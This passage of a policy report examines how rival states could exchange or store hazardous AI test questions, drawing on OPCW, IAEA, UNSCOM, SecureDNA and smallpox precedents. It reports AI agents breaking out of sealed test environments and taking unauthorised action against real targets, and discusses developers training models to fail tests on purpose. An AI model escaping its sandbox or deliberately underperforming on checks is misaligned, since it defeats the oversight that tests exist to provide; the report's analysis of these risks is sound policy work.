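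The best-documented breach at the OPCW came from inside the organisation. In 2018 it sent a team to Syria to investigate an alleged chemical attack in the town of Douma. In May 2019, an unauthorised engineering assessment by one of its inspectors appeared on a website critical of the investigation. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that this inspector had given university professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected files. He had also shown his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to know. A second inspector had continued to discuss Highly Protected information with OPCW staff after leaving the organisation.

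The investigators interviewed 29 people and examined email records and the drive. They still could not establish who had given the assessment to the website, partly because both inspectors refused to cooperate. The organisation responded by increasing confidentiality training and having staff declare each year that they understood their obligations.

The two men disputed the Douma findings. The OPCW said the first had played a minor role and had not seen much of the later evidence. According to a dissenting account in a United Nations document (2020), the team had serious doubts by July 2018 about whether a chemical attack had taken place. Outsiders can't easily settle the argument because some of the evidence is confidential. An inspectorate for AI tests could face the same problem if one of its experts believed a model had wrongly passed. Unless it gave dissenters an authorised way to challenge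 a result, some might go to the press.

### What the nuclear inspectorate publishes

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) notes that the founders of the OPCW modelled it on the IAEA. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement, INFCIRC/153, dates from the early 1970s and requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and to ask for only the minimum information it needs. If a country considers a facility's design especially sensitive, inspectors can study the drawings on the country's premises instead of taking copies to Vienna.

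The agreement forbids the agency to pass on what it learns, except to staff who need the information for their work and, to the extent necessary, to the Board of Governors. The agency can publish summaries of a country's nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the country agrees.

The Additional Protocol of 1997 (INFCIRC/540) gives inspectors access to more places but also adds protections for sensitive information. A country can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a bomb, as long as the agency can still check for undeclared nuclear work. The protocol also requires a "stringent regime" to protect confidential information, and the Board approves and reviews that regime. As nuclear powers, the United States and China accept these inspections voluntarily and on narrower terms. The US version allows the United States to exclude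 places and information on national security grounds.

Under the standard agreement, a country can reject any inspector the agency proposes or withdraw its consent later, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. The right to refuse inspectors is meant to keep out spies, but a country can also use it to exclude the people most likely to notice something wrong. Iran used it in September 2023 against several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, conceded that the agreement formally allowed this, but called the step disproportionate and unprecedented.

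Each year the agency publishes its conclusions without the measurements behind them, but readers can tell from the wording roughly how much it was able to check. For some countries with both agreements in force, it concludes that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For countries with only the standard agreement, it concludes this only about *declared* material, because it has less power to look for anything hidden.

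These short conclusions are informative because the agency's methods and units are public. For example, it uses a "significant quantity" of 8 kg for plutonium, about the amount at which it can no longer rule out the possibility of a bomb. A no-uplift finding has no such unit, because governments have not agreed on how large an increase in a novice's success rate is meaningful. A one-line verdict from an AI inspectorate would therefore be less informative to them.

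### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

Both bodies' rules assume that inspectors work for the inspectorate and not for their own governments. That assumption failed in Iraq in the 1990s. After the Gulf War, the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM borrowed many of its experts from national governments, which often kept paying them. It also depended on those governments for intelligence, including photographs from an American U-2 spy plane.

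Iraq hid documents and equipment from the inspectors, so in the mid-1990s UNSCOM began intercepting Iraqi communications to learn how the concealment worked. The United States supplied much of the help. In early 1999, The Washington Post reported that over three years American intelligence services had also put their own agents and eavesdropping equipment into the inspection system, without telling UNSCOM, to listen to the Iraqi military. American officials said their support was meant to help the commission overcome Iraqi deception. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied knowingly letting any government use the commission for spying.

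By then the inspections had stopped. UNSCOM's staff left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed it, and never returned. The targets included units that guarded Saddam Hussein, which made Iraq's complaints about spying more believable.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in 1999 with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, wanted intelligence to flow one way, from governments to the inspectors. Making the inspectors UN employees addressed divided loyalties, but it could not guarantee that none secretly worked for a government.

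AI tests would be open to the same abuse, since most people who know how to run them work for a developer or a national institute. Test software that B installed in A's data centre could also be used for spying, as the monitoring equipment in Iraq was. B's testers might not know that their own intelligence service had altered it.

### Iran's complaints about leaks

Iran has complained for years that the IAEA fails to protect its secrets. It says, among other things, that the agency's reports contain more detail than its agreement with Iran allows. The agency's Board of Governors may receive specific information only to the extent necessary, so the dispute is partly about what the Board needs. The reports are restricted, but they regularly reach journalists soon after governments receive them. Because so many governments hold copies, a leaked report doesn't prove that the agency leaked it.

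In June 2010 Iran barred two International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, accusing them of writing a false report and revealing its contents before publication. The agency replied that the report was accurate and that it had full confidence in both inspectors.

Iranian officials made a more serious charge after several of the country's nuclear scientists were killed, suggesting that the killers had used information gathered by inspectors. In 2012 Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation and the survivor of a 2010 bomb attack, told the IAEA's annual conference that terrorists and saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. No public evidence links the attacks to safeguards data, and foreign intelligence services had other sources. The Security Council, for example, had put Abbasi-Davani's name on a public sanctions list in 2007. Still, the IAEA can't easily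 prove that its files played no part.

An inspected state has also allegedly obtained inspectors' secrets. In May 2025 the agency told its Board it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Iran rejected the charge. If the charge was true, Iran could have learned what the inspectors suspected and prepared for their questions. Similarly, if B gave an inspectorate its own secret test questions, A could steal them and prepare for the test.

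### Applying the rules to AI test data

Many of these rules would need only small changes to cover an exchange between A and B:

| Rule | Use in an AI test | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the minimum | B asks about scope, baselines and miss rates before asking for questions | Yes |
| Three levels, chosen by the supplier | Scores are Restricted, item-level results Protected, and questions, answers and transcripts Highly Protected | Yes |
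| Need-to-know, access logs and 30 days' notice | A knows in advance which of B's experts will read each file | Yes, while the files stay on a controlled system |
| Right to reject inspectors | A turns away an expert from B's weapons laboratories | Yes, but qualified experts are scarce |
| Managed access | B reads a random part of the test on A's premises | Partly |
| Blind matching | Software searches the model's replies and reports only agreed matches | The method fits, but there is no agreed list |
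| No samples abroad | Weights and transcripts stay in A's country | Yes, but B depends on A's machines |
| Dispute commission | A panel hears complaints about leaks | Yes, though it can't undo one |
| Published conclusions | An inspectorate releases only a verdict | Partly, without an agreed measure of uplift |

Random access could give B a fair idea of a test's quality without requiring A to reveal all of it. Suppose A divides 200 questions into 20 batches of 10, and has padded four of the batches with questions so obscure that even a dangerous model would fail them. If B's experts read five batches chosen at random, a quarter of the test, they have about a 72% chance of finding at least one padded batch. But they would also have seen 50 real weapons questions, while a chemical inspector who chooses five ordinary buildings out of 20 may learn very little.

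Blind matching is difficult here because it would require a list of dangerous answers, which would itself be a data hazard. The list would resemble the answer key that A was trying to protect, and A and B would have to write it together. The treaty's lists of chemicals are public because knowing a nerve agent's name or mass spectrum doesn't teach anyone how to make it.

Language is also harder to match than chemicals. A compound gives much the same spectrum in any laboratory, but a model can explain the same laboratory technique in many ways, or spread it over several replies that each look harmless. If another AI model did the matching, A and B could test it as the chemists test their instrument, by including replies they already know should match.

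A more basic problem is that someone can copy a file and leave the original in place, looking the same. Inspectors in a chemical plant can account for all eight parts of a sample, and the IAEA can weigh plutonium and notice if some is missing. An access log shows who opened a file, but not who photographed the screen. The Douma investigators knew what was on the USB drive only because they could examine it.

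The penalties also suit commercial secrets better than weapons knowledge. A company that loses a recipe may suffer for a few years, and the threat of dismissal or prosecution may be enough to keep most employees honest. But if an answer key reached a terrorist group, punishing the person responsible would not get it back. A could reduce the danger by keeping the files in a reading room in its own country and searching B's experts for cameras and drives as they leave, but the experts would still remember some of what they had read, and specialists would remember the most useful answers best.

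## Who should design and keep the test material

Anyone who reads weapons questions can remember them, so A and B need to decide who writes the questions and who keeps them afterwards. Testing a model involves writing the questions, storing them, running the test, and deciding whether the score is alarming. One organisation often does all four jobs, although they need different skills and create different temptations.

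### Who does each job today

Developers do all four for many of their own tests. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much testing still happens inside the companies that build the models. A developer knows its model better than anyone and can test it long before release, but a bad result could delay a valuable product. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as British prime minister, objects in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* to letting companies "mark their own homework".

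Contractors do some of this work. Scale AI built the chemistry test DualChem with the American institute. The government chose the subject, and Scale supplied the questions and tested the models. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government should analyse the results and make the policy decisions. Scale also offered to build similar tests in any field the government cared about. A contractor gains if officials stay worried enough to order another test, but one that also works for developers may not want to alarm officials.

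A contractor that tests for several developers can also spread one mistake among them. Several developers hired the company Irregular to run cyber tests, and in 2026 some of their models reached real systems from test environments that should have been sealed off. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to the same fault in one test scenario. The article recommends recording the exact configuration of every test, so that the tester can later work out which results a fault affected.

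The think-tank CEPA notes that national institutes can use security information that developers don't have, and AISI draws some of its roughly 100 staff from British intelligence agencies. But an institute answers to a government that may want AI investment or want to use the model itself. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) also points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. This gives AISI a reason to stay on good terms with them.

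| Job | What it requires | How someone could distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the questions | Weapons expertise | Choose questions that even a dangerous model would fail |
| Storing them | Security | Show them to the developer, which trains its model to fail them |
| Running the test | Access to the model and skill at elicitation | Stop trying too early |
| Reading the result | Judgement about risk | Move the threshold after seeing the score |

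Dividing the jobs among four organisations does not automatically make a test more honest, because any one of them can spoil it. If each has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, there is about a 19% chance that at least one is. Separation helps when the organisations can catch each other cheating. The OPCW separates the jobs in the exams that laboratories must pass before they can analyse its samples. One laboratory prepares the exam samples, another helps mark the answers, and the candidates don't know what the samples contain.

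Storage is probably the easiest job to give to an outsider, because a custodian doesn't need to understand the questions. A would probably prefer a custodian that couldn't understand them.

### What went wrong at the British institute

Even an experienced tester can lose control of a test. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems during a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had given AI agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters to see what an attacker could do with them. Some of the agents then took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

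AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October it described its repairs in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed the tests and their environments. It was resuming most of its testing that week, but called this only the first phase of the work.

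This account of the repairs comes from AISI itself, though its openness about the failure makes it easier to believe. The incident involved agents attacking outside targets, not stealing weapons questions. But if a custodian stored its questions on the network where it tested agents, an agent might find them. A custodian that also runs tests should store its questions on a physically separate system.

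The National Cyber Security Centre helped AISI with the repairs. The Centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so its help would reassure Washington but probably worry Beijing.

### A third country's institute

Britain would like to be the neutral party. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has presented the country as an "honest broker" between nations policing AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI suits the role because neither AI superpower created it. It is also well funded. The Indian Express puts its government funding at £360 million, while its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and CEPA reports that all of them were fixed before the model's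 release.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 at the start of September 2026 without letting any organisation outside the United States test it first, according to a letter from AISI's director quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The White House then reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had examined them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days. When a reporter asked whether the access would last, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country reliant on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

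A custodian that only stored questions would not need access to models, so a similar ban would not stop its work. But China could reasonably expect Britain to give way if the United States asked for something else, such as to see China's questions. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that AISI's partnership with the American government was "very robust" and rested on the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He could also imagine sharing a warning with China about a model that could help build a biological weapon. China could accept such a warning without trusting Britain to keep its secrets.

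Singapore would be easier than Britain for Beijing to accept. It has close ties with both powers, and its institute has already supplied confidential prompts for the sealed test of a Google DeepMind model. It probably has far fewer weapons specialists than Britain, but that matters less for storing test material than for designing it. Its institute, like Britain's, is part of a government that could order it to give access to the material.

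### An inspectorate or a new treaty body

The OPCW and the IAEA have stronger legal protection. Their agreements with the Netherlands and Austria make their premises and archives inviolable, so the local police can't search them with only a warrant.

Neither body covers biology, the field where uplift worries governments most. The Biological Weapons Convention has only a small support unit in Geneva. The existing inspectorates would also need their members' approval to take on a new job, and A and B would both want to keep some of those members away from weapons questions.

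If A and B created a new body, they could limit its membership to themselves and write its rules for this one purpose. The main drawback is the time it would take. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and has still not taken effect, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Yet the commission preparing for the treaty has built and operates a worldwide network of monitoring stations. A and B could similarly start with a provisional body and leave ratification for later.

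### Two foundations that screen DNA orders

Private foundations already do related work in biology. Companies that make DNA to order want to refuse orders for DNA from dangerous organisms, but publishing the full list of what they check for could help people evade the check or draw attention to a newly discovered threat. Customers also want to keep their orders private. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, tries to protect both the list and the orders by comparing them in scrambled form.

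*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips et al., 2024) describes how SecureDNA works. Software at the DNA company cuts an order into short pieces. Someone could easily guess pieces this short from an ordinary hash, just as they could guess the yes-or-no answers in a hashmark, so SecureDNA uses a hash that also depends on a secret key, which it divides among several servers.

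1. The company's software disguises each piece with a random number and sends it to the key servers.
2. The servers apply the key together, without seeing the piece or putting the whole key in one place.
3. The software removes the disguise, which leaves the hash, and sends the hash to a database.
4. The database, which holds only hashes of the hazards, replies whether any of them match.

Baum and colleagues give an example with five key servers, any three of which can do the work. The servers replace their parts of the key periodically, perhaps every two weeks, so a thief would have to break into three of them within the same period.

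Baum and colleagues write that, by design, no one knows the complete list of hazards in readable form. A scientist can add a hazard without revealing it to the servers, the database or the other contributing scientists. But *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2026) describes a curator who fills the readable list and knows what it contains. It also calls the foundation the "singular root of trust", because the foundation generates the key and issues the certificates on which the rest of the system depends.

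Sherman and colleagues found that SecureDNA's servers never confirmed who was contacting them, though they didn't break the cryptography. An attacker who tricked an honest DNA company into connecting to a corrupted server could pose as that company and get around the query limits that protect the list. SecureDNA fixed this in its next version. Its team also told Sherman and colleagues that keeping the list secret was not very important, since public documents already describe most known hazards. In 2024 every entry was a public hazard, so the published record gives little evidence of how well the system would protect a secret that a government badly wanted.

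SecureDNA's international collaboration may be more useful to A and B than its cryptography. Baum and colleagues include researchers from the United States, China, Denmark, Switzerland and Israel. To stay neutral, the project refused government money. Its donors included the American funder Open Philanthropy and an anonymous philanthropist from mainland China. The team tested the system on DNA orders from companies in the United States, Europe and China. American and Chinese scientists have therefore already worked together to build a system for guarding biological secrets, though without their governments.

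The cryptography carries over less well. SecureDNA only compares hashes, so its database never needs the hazards in readable form. A model can't answer a hashed question, so somebody has to make the questions readable for each test, even if that happens inside a sealed machine.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva foundation launched in 2024 with the help of the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, avoids holding secrets. It offers free, open-source order-screening software that DNA companies run on their own computers, so it doesn't need to collect their orders or keep a secret list. A foundation for AI tests could likewise publish scoring rules, report formats and harmless practice questions. Both states could use these immediately, but someone else would still have to keep the dangerous questions.

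The table compares the candidates as possible keepers of those questions. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Candidate | Expertise | Security | Host-state law | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | Strong in AI, with weapons specialists elsewhere in government | Recently improved after a public failure | The government can order it to open the store | Good for Washington, poor for Beijing |
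| Singapore's institute | Good in AI, probably thinner on weapons | Little public record | The government can order it to open the store | Fair for both |
| OPCW or IAEA | Strong in one weapons field, thin on AI | Long experience with secrets | Inviolable archives | Both states are members, but others would have a say |
| New treaty body | Must hire everyone | Both states can shape the design | Inviolable archives, if the host agrees | Good, if they can agree to create it |
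| Private foundation | Can recruit from both countries | Depends on its budget | Ordinary courts can order it to hand over files | Fair, though governments may distrust private control |

### The two smallpox repositories

A and B could also each keep their own store instead of sharing a neutral one, as Washington and Moscow did with smallpox. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories around the world destroyed or handed over their samples. By 1984 only two authorised collections remained, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Russia later moved its collection to Vector, a laboratory in Siberia. WHO teams periodically inspect both sites, and a WHO committee reviews proposed research on the virus.

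Each rival therefore holds its own stock, and an international body inspects it. The arrangement outlasted the Soviet Union, probably in part because neither side had to give the other anything. A and B could likewise each keep their own test questions at home and let an inspector confirm that nobody had changed or moved them. B would learn that A had looked after its test, but not whether the test was any good.

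Smallpox inspectors can only examine the stocks they know about. In 2014, workers clearing a storeroom at a US government research campus near Washington found six forgotten vials labelled as smallpox, and two contained live virus. If a government can lose track of vials of virus for decades, inspectors are unlikely to find a hidden copy of a computer file.

The two countries also still have their stocks. WHO's member states once set June 1999 as the date for destroying them, but postponed it repeatedly. A and B should probably agree on an expiry date for each set of questions before they store it, though neither could prove that it had deleted every copy.

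### Splitting the key between three holders

*Split custody* means dividing control of the material so that no holder can open it alone. The owner encrypts the question file with a long key, divides the key into parts and gives one to each holder. If the key were simply cut into three pieces, each holder would know a third of it, and losing one piece could lock the file for good. The cryptographer Adi Shamir, one of SecureDNA's designers, published a better method in 1979.

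Real keys are enormous numbers, but this example uses a small one, 4. The arithmetic works like a clock with 11 hours, numbered 0 to 10, so 11 becomes 0 and 13 becomes 2. The owner secretly picks a random step, say 3, and keeps adding it to the key. A gets 4 + 3 = 7, B gets 7 + 3 = 10, and a neutral custodian gets 10 + 3 = 13, which is 2 on this clock.

| Who cooperates | How they find the key | Result |
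|---|---|---|
| A and B | The step is 10 − 7 = 3, so the key is 7 − 3 | 4 |
| B and the custodian | The step is 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 on the clock, so the key is 10 − 3 − 3 | 4 |
| A and the custodian | Two steps make 2 − 7 = −5, which is 6 on the clock, so one step is 3 and the key is 7 − 3 | 4 |
| B alone | B knows that the key plus two steps makes 10, but every key fits some step | Any of the 11 numbers, all equally likely |

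A holder with only one part learns nothing about the key, however powerful its computers are. If a fire destroys one part, the holders of the other two can still open the file.

This also gives B a limited right to audit A. If A deposits its questions under this scheme and later reports a pass that B doubts, B and the custodian could open the file together, even if A objected. The custodian would then be deciding a dispute between the two states, so its neutrality would matter a great deal.

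The risk is easy to underestimate because B already holds one part. Suppose that, over some period, a thief has an independent 5% chance of stealing each part, and each holder has a separate 5% chance of losing its part. The table compares two ways of splitting the key with giving the whole key to one custodian.

| Arrangement | Chance that an outside thief can open the file | Chance that B can open it by theft | Chance that lost parts lock the file |
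|---|---|---|---|
| One custodian holds the whole key | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Any two of three parts | 0.7% | 9.8% | 0.7% |
| All three parts | 0.01% | 0.25% | 14.3% |

The two-of-three scheme protects A well against terrorists but protects it less well against B than a single custodian would. B already holds one part and could steal the second from either of the other two holders. Requiring all three parts protects A from B, but then A could block every audit by refusing to cooperate or by claiming to have lost its part. If A worries mainly about terrorists, it should probably choose two of three. For questions that reveal A's biodefence priorities, requiring all three would be safer.

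Split custody protects a file only until someone opens it, because B's experts would remember the questions after an audit even if the key changed.

### Letting each side write half

A and B could instead each write half of a 200-question test, and both would run the whole test on their own models. Neither would then depend entirely on a test the other had written.

When A tests its own model, B has little reason to trust the results on A's half of the questions, because A could have trained the model to fail them. B would rely mainly on its own 100 questions, which give a less precise result than all 200 would. At a score of 50%, the standard error rises from 3.5 to 5 percentage points.

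Comparing the halves could expose cheating. If A's model scores 10% on A's questions and 45% on B's, the gap is about six standard errors, far too large to be chance. A might reply that B's questions are easier. The two sides could check by running an open-weight model on both halves. A is probably right if that model also does much better on B's questions, but A would need another explanation for the gap if the model does equally well on both.

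This plan needs no neutral experts, but each state's questions could show the other what it fears. Split custody keeps a stored file closed but doesn't improve the questions in it. A and B could combine the two approaches if each wrote half the questions, stored them under a divided key, and unlocked them only inside a sealed machine.

### Theft and lost neutrality

A joint store would hold both states' questions, so one successful theft would expose both sets. Spies have targeted a similar organisation, the OPCW. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers after catching them outside its headquarters with equipment for hacking its wireless network. Even a developer with no interest in weapons might want the questions, because it could train its model to fail them, which would make later no-uplift findings worthless. The custodian could limit the damage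 by storing each state's questions separately and keeping only those still in use.

Neutrality is also hard for outsiders to check. For decades Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and rigged many of its machines to read the messages. A Chinese official could fairly cite that case against any Swiss custodian, even SecureDNA, a foundation that is open about its donors.

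Even an honest custodian would have to employ experts who are citizens of some country. It would have to ask governments to vet its staff, since they issue security clearances, and each government would then know which employees to approach. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and American agencies used UN inspectors in Iraq to gather intelligence. The custodian could require one American and one Chinese employee to be present whenever anyone opened a file. That would make it difficult for either to copy the file unseen, but both could still read it.

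### Keeping the questions up to date

A custodian does not gather intelligence or investigate terrorist plots, so if police find that a group has tried a new approach, the custodian won't know to ask about it unless a government passes on the information. A would hesitate to share it, because B's experts would learn from the new question what A had just discovered.

SecureDNA's way of adding hazards suggests a partial solution. A could submit a sealed question that neither the custodian nor B could read, and the machine running the test could unlock it with the other questions. But B could not check whether the question was any good, which is true of any hidden question in an enclave.

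The custodian also needs to keep some old questions so that it can compare new models with earlier ones. If it replaced 50 of 200 questions each year, it could use the other 150 to compare scores from one year to the next. But questions become less reliable with repeated use, and public weapons-knowledge tests have become too easy for models within a couple of years. Governments would probably contribute older intelligence to a shared store and keep their newest questions for their own tests.

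## Whether the hazard is overstated

Sealed machines, inspectors and divided keys cost money, and A and B would probably need years to negotiate them. If the material isn't very dangerous, the two states would do better to exchange it and accept a small risk. A sceptic could make that case with five claims:

- Most of the knowledge in a weapons test is already public.
- B already employs weapons experts.
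- Developers and government institutes already publish results.
- B can test many of A's models itself.
- Secrecy protects weak tests from criticism.

All five are at least partly true, but they apply to different kinds of information. Even if the hazard of sharing scores is overstated, the hazard of sharing answer keys may not be.

### What public knowledge is worth to an attacker

Some public knowledge can be found in an afternoon, but some is scattered over decades of journals and mixed with methods that don't work. Suppose a beginner faces ten problems in tuning a piano, and the library has five plausible remedies for each, of which only one works. If each attempt takes a week, the beginner needs three weeks per problem on average, or 30 weeks in all. Someone with a checked answer key needs only ten weeks, even though every remedy in it was already in the library.

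Careful testers leave out anything a web search could easily answer, so the claim that the knowledge is already public applies less to their tests than to careless ones.

### The toxic molecules of 2022

A small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, showed how much can be done with public knowledge. It designs drugs with software that normally avoids toxic molecules. In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to a conference to speak about how others might misuse such software. The company's scientists made the software favour toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that the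 team needed only a little programming, open data and a 2015 Mac.

This helps the sceptic, though six hours is only the machine time, and the scientists had spent years learning to build such software.

The team published the idea in March 2022 but withheld details of the method, which only the journal's reviewers saw. *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* quotes a description of the team keeping the results "under lock and key". In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the company's chief executive, Ekins, recalls that Spiez Laboratory approved the paper before the team submitted it. The editor and reviewers then cut details that the team had thought safe. After five months of these precautions, the journal accidentally released the paper before anyone had told the team.

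Other specialists doubted that the molecules mattered much. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, pointed out that ways of making traditional chemical weapons are known and partly published, so an attacker would find them easier to use than something new. Cédric Invernizzi co-wrote both this paper and the original one. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, thought the alarm unreasonable because the world already has enough chemical weapons.

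Nobody made or tested the new molecules, so their real toxicity is unknown. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, argues that the danger doesn't depend on their toxicity, because the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software. The team withheld what Bostrom calls a data hazard but published the idea hazard. That choice was defensible because governments can't prepare for a misuse they have never heard of, and the White House science office and the FBI were among those who contacted the company afterwards. But Ekins later asked whether the team should have published.

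### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

Officials had faced a harder case ten years earlier. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. Both teams wanted to publish, but in December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government, recommended that the journals print the general conclusions without the methods. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* called the recommendation unprecedented and quoted the board's chair, Paul Keim, as saying "the worst-case scenarios here are just enormous".

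The board reversed itself three months later. By then, experts had discussed unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting, both teams had revised their papers, and the board had arranged to hear classified security information. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12–6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further changes.

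The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority read the same Fouchier paper and concluded that the viruses did appear to be both. All 18 voters had seen the full manuscript and could question its author, so better access to the facts does not always settle whether a document is dangerous. One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, criticised how the reversal was reached, according to The Scientist's *Flu Review Criticized*.

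The board had also come to think the papers were more useful. The majority said the papers might help health officials recognise a dangerous strain early, and feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding health information. Kawaoka gave a similar explanation in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The minority replied that existing surveillance could not spot a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

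Both groups wanted a secure way to give sensitive details only to people with a legitimate need. No workable system existed, partly because the legal questions were complicated, so in practice the board had to choose between publishing the details and withholding them from nearly everyone. A would face a similar choice if it had no enclave, inspectorate or custodian.

The American government accepted the new advice in April. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that the Dutch government was meanwhile using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to the journal Science. The Dutch government later gave him a licence. Scientific American's *Deadly Pandemic Bird Flu Details Finally Are Made Public* reported that Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May and Science published Fouchier's in June, with eight essays on the risks and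 benefits of such research.

### Why an absence of known harm proves little

No public evidence links the flu papers or the toxic-molecule paper to any attack. This is only weak evidence that the fears were exaggerated, because a rare disaster can take many years to occur. Suppose the flu papers created a 1% chance per year of a deliberate pandemic, which would make publishing them a terrible mistake. There would still be an 87% chance of no such pandemic in the 14 years since. Someone who initially thought the papers were equally likely to be harmless or to create that 1% yearly risk should now put the probability of the second at about 46%, down from 50%. Even with a risk of 19% a year, there would be a 5% chance of no such pandemic in 14 years.

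Some harm might also stay hidden, because a government that used the papers in a secret weapons programme would not announce it. The drug designers also withheld their molecules, and NSABB advised Fouchier to leave out any further information that would help someone build a virus both lethal and transmissible. Both disclosures were therefore partial, so the years without known harm are little evidence of what full publication would have done.

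Brackmann and colleagues recall that arms-control experts once feared that 3D printing would give people equipment for making biological and chemical weapons. By 2022 the technology had not developed in the way they feared, which counts against the most extreme predictions about this hazard.

### What B can do without A's help

The sceptic is right that B's virologists would learn little from A's answer key, but a leak could give it to people who have no experts. B's virologists also don't know how good A's next model is or which attack A is least ready for, and they can learn only part of that from public lists of dangerous agents.

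How much developers already publish depends on the country. Ho and Berg reviewed the biological tests of eight developers in mid-2025 for Epoch AI. Anthropic had reported ten tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no sign that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had released anything about such tests. Beijing could therefore already read much of what an American developer would be willing to send, while Washington had almost nothing from the two Chinese companies. Since then, xAI has cited SecureBio's tests and the Shanghai laboratory has published its own evaluations.

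A risks little by sending B results for models that B can already test, but B also needs those results least. B could still use them to check A's honesty. If B reruns A's test on five open models and gets A's scores each time, it has some reason to believe A's score for a sixth model that it can't test. This evidence is modest, because A may be honest only about results it expects B to check.

Much the same answer to the sceptic applies to the governments' published cyber results. These show that an institute can release scores, even for a restricted model, without any obvious disaster, but not that it could safely release the transcripts.

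### What outsiders could not judge

The sceptic's strongest argument is that secrecy shields weak tests from scrutiny, and Ho and Berg supply the evidence for it. Anthropic's uplift trial of Claude Opus 4 tested how well people could plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. The baseline score for people using only the internet was 25%, so reaching the company's fivefold risk threshold would take a score of 125%. Ho and Berg note that this could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores.

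It did not publish the marking rubric either. A rubric might well contain hazardous detail, but the range of scores probably couldn't help anyone build a weapon. Developers also often left out which elicitation methods they had used, whether these were sufficient and who had done the red-teaming. Ho and Berg concluded that fear of information hazards was unlikely to fully explain the omissions. They pointed out that a developer has an incentive to under-report dangerous abilities or test for them too lightly. Some details may be missing only because an author didn't think readers would need them.

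Ho and Berg had to rely mostly on the developers' own claims. They judged that existing tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they couldn't rule it out and thought Anthropic's stricter safeguards were largely justified.

The earlier calculation gives a rough idea of how much such omissions would weaken A's result as evidence. B began with a 30% suspicion that the model was dangerous and thought A's test equally likely to be good or empty, so a pass lowered its suspicion to 19%. Suppose A adds a page of text, containing no weapons knowledge, that gives the score range, a human baseline and an account of who ran the test. If this makes B 80% confident that the test is good, the same pass lowers B's suspicion to 11%.

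The sceptic's argument is a good reason to release that page, but a much weaker one to release the questions and answers, which A could show to an outside reviewer instead.

### What the nuclear locks show

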